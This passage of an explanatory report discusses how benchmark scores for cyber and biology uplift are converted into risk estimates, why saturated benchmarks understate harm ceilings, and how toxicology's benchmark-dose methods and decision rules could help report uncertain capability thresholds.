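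For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the estimates while playing five invented experts, and one human expert checked them for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, where a comparison was possible, its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, and the humans' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times Claude's.

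The human experts also disagreed more about quantities than about probabilities, and the difference grew as the tasks became harder. Murray and colleagues suggest this may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 1. Agreement near a fixed upper limit is therefore weak evidence that experts know what will happen there.

The team reported results at three levels.

| Level | What attackers' AI can do | Estimated risk |
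|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Not even the easiest chosen task | The reference point |
| State of the art, October 2025 | Tasks up to a middling difficulty on both benchmarks | Above the baseline in seven of nine scenarios |
| Saturated | The hardest task on both benchmarks | Significantly higher again |

At the state-of-the-art level, the largest increase was in invoice fraud by amateurs, because the simulated experts thought AI would help write personalised emails and research victims. Neither benchmark tests these skills, so the estimate assumes that a model good at hacking problems is also good at deceiving people, but a model could improve at one without the other.

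In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, estimated risk fell below the baseline. The simulated experts argued that current AI might mislead or slow down skilled attackers, which would be a real dip below h₀. But Murray and colleagues also found that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, an artefact that lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same.

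The formula used for quantities sets the average at (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest)/6. Suppose the baseline estimate for some quantity runs from 1 to 30 with a best guess of 4, which gives an average of 7.8. If an estimator keeps the best guess at 4 but narrows the range to between 2 and 6, the average falls to 4.0, which almost halves the estimated risk. A comparison with the floor is therefore fair only if both estimates treat uncertainty in the same way.

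Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The models are more useful for showing which assumptions matter, including what "saturated" means.

### Why a saturated benchmark is not maximum harm

SaferAI's models attach an estimate of harm to each chosen task, up to the benchmark's hardest. An AI model that can only just solve the hardest task gets the same estimate as one that could solve much harder tasks. The estimate for the hardest task therefore acts as a ceiling, although the experts never had to say where harm would stop rising.

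Saturation limits only what the test can measure, and it need not occur at the capability level where better AI stops helping attackers do more harm. The two would coincide only if the benchmark's hardest task happened to require exactly that level, and the benchmarks' designers had no reason to arrange that.

The true ceiling could be higher than the saturated estimate if stronger AI found new kinds of attack or drew in more attackers. It could also be lower, because the models leave out any response by defenders, who might use the same AI to find and repair weaknesses first. The models also assume attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities, which would be too pessimistic if developers' safeguards worked.

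Even below saturation, converting a score into a level takes some guesswork. The best BountyBench result the team knew of at the time came from an OpenAI agent that found five vulnerabilities. These were numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in SaferAI's ranking by difficulty, which add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would bring the total above 113, so the team treated the agent as able to solve tasks 1 to 14 and nothing harder. The experts' estimates for this level therefore describe an AI that solves 14 tasks, nine more than the agent solved, but can't solve the three hardest tasks the agent solved.

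The state-of-the-art level, which corresponds to 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench, is also a year old, and Murray and colleagues noted at the time that the BountyBench leaderboard already lacked newer models. OpenAI has since judged that Astra meets its Critical level for cybersecurity. Anyone using these risk models now should rerun both benchmarks with current systems. If those systems solve every task, the result will be the saturated estimate, which should then be treated as a lower bound on capability, not a forecast of the worst case. Murray and colleagues chose unsaturated benchmarks so that their risk models could cover future capabilities, and a benchmark no longer serves that purpose once it saturates.

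### From a benchmark score to a level of harm

An example with one score curve and one harm curve shows what happens when a benchmark saturates before harm does. Let

s = 0.25 + 0.70·σ(x) and h = 0.05 + 0.55·σ(x − 3)

The benchmark curve has a floor of 0.25, a ceiling of 0.95 and a midpoint of 0. The harm curve, measured as a success rate, has a floor of 5%, a ceiling of 60% and a midpoint of 3, so harm rises at a higher capability than the benchmark score does. Both curves have a slope of 1. The table gives the capability and the benchmark score at which harm reaches each level.

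| Harm | Capability | Score | Rise in score since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.70 | 0.717 | |
| 20% | 2.02 | 0.868 | 15.1 points |
| 30% | 2.82 | 0.911 | 4.3 points |
| 40% | 3.56 | 0.931 | 2.0 points |
| 50% | 4.50 | 0.942 | 1.2 points |

Each row adds ten points of harm, but the accompanying rise in score shrinks from 15.1 points to 1.2. The last step covers almost a whole unit of capability, but the score curve is nearly flat there.

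On a test with 200 questions, 1.2 points is two or three questions. A model that scores 0.931 has a 95% interval of about 0.896 to 0.966. The lower end corresponds to 25% harm and the upper end is above the benchmark's ceiling, so harm could be anywhere from 25% to its ceiling of 60%. An evaluator who had to act at 50% harm could not tell from this score whether the model had passed that threshold.

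Assuming a benchmark ceiling of 1 makes the estimated harm too low, as in the earlier example. Here a score of 0.942 would convert to 26% instead of 50%.

Vaccaro and colleagues' proposal to regress uplift on benchmark scores has this problem if the regression is a straight line. Suppose two trials measure harm without error, at capabilities of 0 and 2. The scores are 0.600 and 0.867, and the harm is 7.6% and 19.8%. A line through these points has a slope of 0.46, so it predicts harm of only 24% at the benchmark's ceiling and 26% at a perfect score. The true curve reaches 50% at a score of 0.942. Between the second trial and that score, its average slope is almost nine times the line's.

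Adding a third trial at a capability of 4, where the score is 0.937 and the harm 45%, still leaves errors. The least-squares line fitted to all three points predicts 30% harm at the middle score instead of 20%, and 37% at the highest instead of 45%, so it overstates the danger from the weaker model and understates the danger from the stronger one.

A straight line is right in one case. If the two curves have the same slope and midpoint, they rise together, and the capability terms cancel:

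h = cₕ + (dₕ − cₕ)·(s − cₛ)/(dₛ − cₛ)

Regressing harm on raw scores fits a line from the point where both are at their floors to the point where both are at their ceilings. This assumes that the benchmark and the harm become easier for AI at the same time. The biology trials contradict this assumption for laboratory work. The models already beat experts on benchmarks, but they gave novices no measurable help with the core sequence.

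For curves with different slopes or midpoints, the relation becomes straight after transforming both axes:

ln[(h − cₕ)/(dₕ − h)] = k·ln[(s − cₛ)/(dₛ − s)] − ln K

As before, k is the ratio of the slopes and K depends on the distance between the midpoints. Two perfect trials would then be enough to recover the harm curve, but only if the evaluator knew all four limits. In the example, an evaluator who knew the other three but assumed a harm ceiling of 1 when the true ceiling is 0.60 would put the 50% crossing at a capability of 3.69 instead of 4.50. An evaluator who assumed a ceiling of 0.45 would find no crossing.

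A harder benchmark avoids part of the difficulty. If its midpoint were 3 instead of 0, with the same slope and limits, its scores would rise together with harm, and the step from 40% to 50% would cover 12.7 points of score instead of 1.2. The straight line would then be exact. But choosing such a benchmark in advance requires knowing roughly where the harm curve's midpoint is, and trials near the floor provide very little information about that.

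## Reporting a crossing when the asymptotes are uncertain

An evaluator who does not know the floor and ceiling can still report a crossing, but only as a range. In the two-anchor example, the stronger model scores 0.55 at a capability of 1, and the threshold is a score of 0.80. Suppose a developer plans a model with a capability of 2.6 and wants to claim, before it can run the test, that the model will score below the threshold.

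### From one crossing to a range

The evaluator can check that claim in five steps.

1. Measure the floor by hiding the questions or by testing a capable model that lacks the skill. Suppose the results are compatible with any floor from 0.20 to 0.30.
2. Have people check the items that the strongest tested model fails. If it fails 90 of 200 questions and 10 of those are faulty, the faults alone put the ceiling at about 0.95. Lapses would lower it, and stronger models that guess what a faulty key wants would raise it. Until someone measures the lapse rate, the range has to be wide, say 0.80 to 1.
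3. Write down both ranges before calculating any crossing, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the result.
4. Fit the curve at each combination of floor and ceiling, and drop any combination that fits the anchors badly. With only two anchors, every combination here fits exactly.
5. Report the earliest and latest crossings, including "none".

| Ceiling | Floor 0.20 | Floor 0.25 | Floor 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
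| 1 | 2.59 | 2.44 | 2.25 |
| 0.95 | 2.73 | 2.57 | 2.36 |
| 0.90 | 2.96 | 2.77 | 2.53 |
| 0.85 | 3.42 | 3.18 | 2.88 |
| 0.80 | none | none | none |

The crossing could come at 2.25, much later or never. It comes before 2.6 in six of the fifteen combinations, but that doesn't mean the chance is 40%, because the share depends on the grid spacing the evaluator chose.

Suppose more testing then settles the floor at 0.25. The developer's claim fails if the ceiling is 1 or 0.95 and holds if it is 0.90, with the break-even ceiling at about 0.94. Reporting this break-even value is more useful than reporting only a crossing, because readers can compare it with the audit. Here the faulty items put the ceiling at 0.95, so the claim holds only if lapses lower the ceiling by at least another percentage point.

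When "none" is reported as the crossing on a score curve, it means the test cannot register the threshold, so a model could be dangerous without ever scoring 0.80. On a harm curve, it means something other than the AI keeps harm below the threshold. A report should therefore specify which curve "none" refers to.

The grid also leaves out sampling error. If each anchor score came from 200 questions, the crossing of 2.44 would have a standard error of about 0.65, twice the effect of lowering the ceiling from 1 to 0.90. The evaluator should calculate an interval for every cell of the grid and report the ends of the widest range.

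### What toxicologists report

Chemical regulators have had to report uncertain crossings for decades. Their benchmark dose (BMD) is the dose at which a fitted curve reaches a chosen response, such as 10% extra risk. They usually base safety limits on the lower end of the BMD's confidence interval, called the BMDL. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) describes its approach in *Benchmark dose guidance* (2012), and still presents its software as consistent with that document. *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022) describes the European Food Safety Authority's approach.

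Both guides recommend this method over an older one, which takes the highest tested dose that shows no significant harm. Under the older method, smaller studies tend to give higher "safe" doses because they are less likely to detect harm. EPA notes that if none of 10 animals shows an effect, the true rate could still be as high as 31%, compared with 7% if none of 50 does. With the BMDL, a more precise study narrows the interval and so tends to raise the permitted dose.

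AI developers would have the same incentive to run small trials if "no significant uplift" were enough to clear a model. If they instead had to show that the lower limit of the crossing was above the model's capability, a small trial would make that harder.

Toxicologists normally estimate the background response, which is the floor of their curve. EPA allows modellers to fix it at zero only when the outcome clearly would not occur without exposure. Success at a laboratory task does not meet that condition, because some novices succeed without AI.

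More and colleagues estimate the plateau for measurements on a continuous scale, such as organ weight. For yes-or-no outcomes, all eight of their standard curves level off at 1. Assuming a plateau of 1 would be risky for a harm curve, but it causes little error in toxicology because the chosen response is usually near the bottom of the curve.

The harm curve from the previous section, with a floor of 5%, a true ceiling of 60%, a midpoint of 3 and a slope of 1, shows why. Suppose error-free trials at capabilities of 1 and 3 give harm of 11.6% and 32.5%. An extra risk of 10% corresponds to harm of 14.5%, which lies between the two results. The true curve reaches that level at a capability of 1.43, and a curve refitted with the ceiling fixed at 100% reaches it at 1.48. The gap is larger for harm of 50%, which lies beyond both results. The true curve reaches it at 4.50 and the refitted curve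 at 3.93. An AI evaluator can therefore copy the practice of fixing the ceiling only if the harm threshold is low and the trial results lie on both sides of it.

The method can also fail in toxicology when the data are poor. Sometimes every tested dose gives about the same response, well above the chosen response level, which means the whole rise happens below the lowest dose. EPA warns that the benchmark dose (BMD) then depends solely on the choice of model, and that goodness of fit does not help to choose one. It recommends collecting data in the missing range. The two-anchor example has the same problem at the other end of the curve.

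### Profile likelihood, priors and averaging

With more than two anchors, the data can rule out parts of the grid, and profile likelihood does this systematically. For each of many trial values of the crossing, the analyst adjusts all the other parameters to fit the data as well as possible and records the log-likelihood. The lowest trial value whose log-likelihood is within 1.35 of the maximum is the one-sided 95% lower limit. EPA generally prefers this method to calculating limits from a standard error because its intervals tend to contain the true value about as often as they should.

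The earlier four-anchor example shows the advantage of the profile likelihood. With both asymptotes free, the estimated crossing was 2.57 with a standard error of 1.04. Subtracting 1.645 standard errors gives a lower limit of 0.86, which is far too low, because the model at a capability of 2 was expected to score only 0.72. No rising curve that reaches 0.80 by a capability of 2 fits such a score on 200 questions, so the profile likelihood puts the lower limit above 2. It gives no upper limit, because a curve with a ceiling of 0.80 also fits the four scores well, so the correct report is "after 2, possibly never".

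A prior can narrow this range by adding outside knowledge about the floor and ceiling. More and colleagues describe each prior by a minimum, a most likely value, a maximum and a number that sets how strongly the prior favours the most likely value. Setting that number to 0 makes every value between the minimum and maximum equally probable. An evaluator could give the ceiling a minimum of 0.80, a most likely value of 0.95 and a maximum of 1, and cite the audit as the reason.

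The European guidance tells analysts to decide before the analysis whether to use such a prior, and to justify it. It advises against adding one afterwards to narrow an interval that came out too wide. In one of its examples, informative priors made the BMD estimate much more precise, though badly centred ones would bias it.

Model averaging combines several curves, giving more weight to those that fit better. Aerts (2026) describes it in *A new Bayesian framework for dose response modelling and benchmark dose determination* as a way to account for uncertainty about which model is correct. In 2012, EPA considered averaging promising but told modellers to select one well-fitting, plausible curve for the time being. EPA's *Benchmark Dose Software (BMDS) User Guide* now lists Bayesian averaging among its methods for yes-or-no outcomes. European guidance from More and colleagues makes averaging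 the preferred method.

Averaging over ceilings applies the same idea, but the results depend on which quantity the analyst averages. Suppose the floor is 0.25, and the evaluator assigns weights of 25%, 40%, 20%, 10% and 5% to ceilings of 1, 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, respectively. All five curves fit both anchors exactly, so the data cannot change these weights.

| Method | Result | Planned model at 2.6 |
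|---|---|---|
| Average the crossings, leaving out "none" | 2.64 | Below the threshold |
| Average the curves, then find the crossing | 2.63 | Below the threshold |
| Keep the whole distribution of crossings | Median 2.57, with 65% of the weight before 2.6 | Probably above the threshold |

The first two methods place a model below the threshold when it has probably crossed it, because a few late crossings pull the average up. More and colleagues report that averaging the curves works better than averaging the doses, which may be more sensitive to extreme values. Their Bayesian method corresponds to the last row. It can also include "none", since a crossing that never comes counts as later than 2.6.

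### Capability is not a dose

The horizontal axis also has errors, because an AI evaluator has to infer capability from test scores, whereas a toxicologist chooses and measures each dose. Suppose the ceiling is 0.90, which puts the crossing at 2.77, and the planned model's capability of 2.6 has a standard error of 0.2. Even if the curve is exactly right, the model has about a one-in-five chance of being past the crossing. Random errors in the anchors' capabilities also tend to flatten the fitted curve, which makes the estimated crossing too high when it lies beyond the anchors.

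The toxicologist can also add a group that receives no chemical and a group that receives a very large dose. Researchers can't request a model with a capability of 4 to find out where the curve levels off. Two models are also less comparable than two doses of the same chemical, because models differ in many ways besides overall capability.

Toxicologists also extrapolate in a safer direction. They estimate a low-response dose, preferably inside the tested range, and divide it by uncertainty factors to allow for differences between animals and people. AI evaluators often extrapolate upwards, from weaker models to stronger ones, where an error can cause them to miss a crossing.

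The rules for rejecting a poor estimate do not transfer directly from doses to capability scales. More and colleagues suggest considering alternatives to the BMDL if the BMD's upper limit is more than 50 times its lower limit, though they say that nobody has tested this cut-off empirically. Ratios make sense for doses because a dose of zero means no chemical. The zero of a capability scale is arbitrary, so an evaluator would have to set a maximum difference between the limits instead, such as one year of progress.

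### Three ways to act on the range

One policy is to act at the earliest plausible crossing, mainly because a false claim of inability could be very harmful. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that the earlier example, a ten-point rise in the share of undergraduates able to synthesise a virus, might increase the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist from 0.1% to 0.6%, equivalent to about 10,000 expected deaths a year. This estimate is very uncertain, but even a much smaller figure would justify some safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary.

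In the grid, the earliest crossing is 2.25, so this policy would require safeguards for the planned model. Critics can object that someone can always propose a more extreme assumption. For example, adding a floor of 0.35 would move the earliest crossing to 1.97. If the ranges are wide enough, every new model triggers the rule, and developers pay for safeguards that also hinder legitimate users. The policy gives developers a reason to measure the floor and ceiling, since better measurements usually narrow the range, but this helps little with the harm ceiling, which nobody can yet measure directly.

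A second policy weights the possible crossings by their probability, so that one unlikely combination cannot determine the decision. The probability at which the developer should act depends on how bad each of the two possible mistakes is. If missing a crossing is R times as bad as adding needless safeguards, the expected loss is lowest when the developer acts once the probability of having crossed exceeds 1/(1 + R). This threshold is 50% for R = 1 and 5% for R = 19.

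In the Bayesian version of the benchmark dose, the true dose has a 5% probability of being below the BMDL, so using the BMDL as a trigger amounts to treating a missed crossing as 19 times as bad as a false alarm. A large R moves the weighted rule towards the earliest crossing, so the first two policies differ less than they seem to. The choice between them depends mainly on whether anyone can defend the weights. In the example, the probability of having crossed could fall from 65% to 25% if weight moved from a ceiling of 0.95 to one of 0.90, and this change would be consistent with both anchors.

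In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) propose something in between. Their memo, based on an expert meeting at Oxford, recommends safety buffers that keep borderline systems out of a lower risk category. The size of the buffer would depend on the measurement error and grow with the severity of the potential harm. Shrinking it at the higher levels would require stronger evidence. This makes caution explicit without requiring a probability for every ceiling, but someone still has to decide how large the error is, including the error from unknown asymptotes.

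The third policy is to refuse to extrapolate. More and colleagues note that, strictly speaking, a fitted model is valid only within the range of the data. An evaluator following this rule would report the crossing as "above 1", because 1 is the capability of the strongest model tested. Nobody could then influence the result by choosing a convenient ceiling.

But the developer still has to decide what to do with the planned model. If the default is to release models until a test shows danger, refusing to extrapolate has the same effect as predicting no crossing. If the default is to require safeguards until a test shows safety, safeguards start at a capability of 1, much earlier than the 2.25 of the supposedly extreme policy. Refusing to extrapolate works best when a direct test is quick. A benchmark may take only a few days, but a trial with novices can take months, and some other rule has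 to apply until it finishes.

If a release decision cannot wait for a direct test, the lower limit is the better choice, provided the evaluator sets the ranges in advance and bases them on measurements. The median and the full range are more informative for planning, such as deciding when to have safeguards ready.

### Choosing the next anchor

More data would reduce the disagreement between these policies, but some anchors help far more than others. The table compares the predictions of two curves, one with a ceiling of 1 and the other with a ceiling of 0.90, both with a floor of 0.25. The last column gives the approximate number of questions needed for an 80% chance of rejecting the 0.90 ceiling if the true ceiling is 1. This calculation uses a one-sided test at the 5% level and treats the first two anchors as exact.

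| Capability of the new anchor | Score if d = 1 | Score if d = 0.90 | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.730 | 0.712 | 3,700 |
| 2.6 | 0.822 | 0.784 | 700 |
| 3 | 0.869 | 0.819 | 330 |
| 4 | 0.945 | 0.869 | 100 |

Testing a model at 4 would provide the most information about the ceiling, but that model would arrive more than a year after the planned one. Once the planned model exists, the evaluator can test whether it reaches 0.80 without using a curve. However, the two predictions are only about two points either side of that threshold, so a 200-question test would often be too imprecise to determine whether the model had reached it.

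Testing a strong existing model on the 200 very easy questions suggested earlier would be quicker. It should fail none of them if the ceiling is 1 and about 20 if the ceiling is 0.90.

Harm trials need a different substitute, because novices' success on an easy task does not show how many could complete a hard one. Researchers could give novices a human expert as an adviser, standing in for a much stronger AI. If 40% then succeeded, the ceiling would probably be at least 40%, though an AI more patient or knowledgeable than the expert might help more of them succeed. Such a trial would take as long as any other, but researchers could run it without waiting for a stronger model.

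Where the data points lie on the curve can matter more than sample size. EPA describes simulations of animal studies in which the narrowest intervals came from designs where two doses produced responses above background, one of them near the chosen response. In those designs, doubling the number of litters per group from 10 to 20 brought almost no benefit. In the worst designs, only one group had an elevated response, and it was far above the chosen response. For AI trials, this is a reason to test a new model whose expected harm is close to the threshold rather than repeat a trial on an old model near the floor. If the threshold is itself close to the ceiling, the evaluator also needs data from the flat top of the curve.

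### When a test can no longer rule anything out

A safety test may saturate before anyone has found the crossing. A score near the ceiling then cannot support a claim that the model is unable to cause harm, but it doesn't show that the model is dangerous either.

Anthropic responded to this doubt cautiously with Claude Opus 4, turning on stronger protections without first establishing that the model had the capability. This is close to acting at the earliest plausible crossing, although the company presented the decision as a judgment and not as the result of a fitted curve. This reasoning is harder to apply at the company's next threshold, the replacement of extremely specialised expertise. Once every leading model correctly answers questions about basic laboratory knowledge, developers can't use those questions to rule out the more advanced capability, so they need harder tests or expert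 judgment.

Under OpenAI's framework, if every new model exceeds an automated test's indicative threshold, the test can no longer clear any of them, and the decision depends on the more expensive studies. Developers can also compare a new model with an existing one, as Beam's developers did. This can show whether a release adds to the help already available, without an estimate of the ceiling. But it does not locate the crossing, and a series of models that each add a little could pass the threshold without any single comparison showing a large increase.
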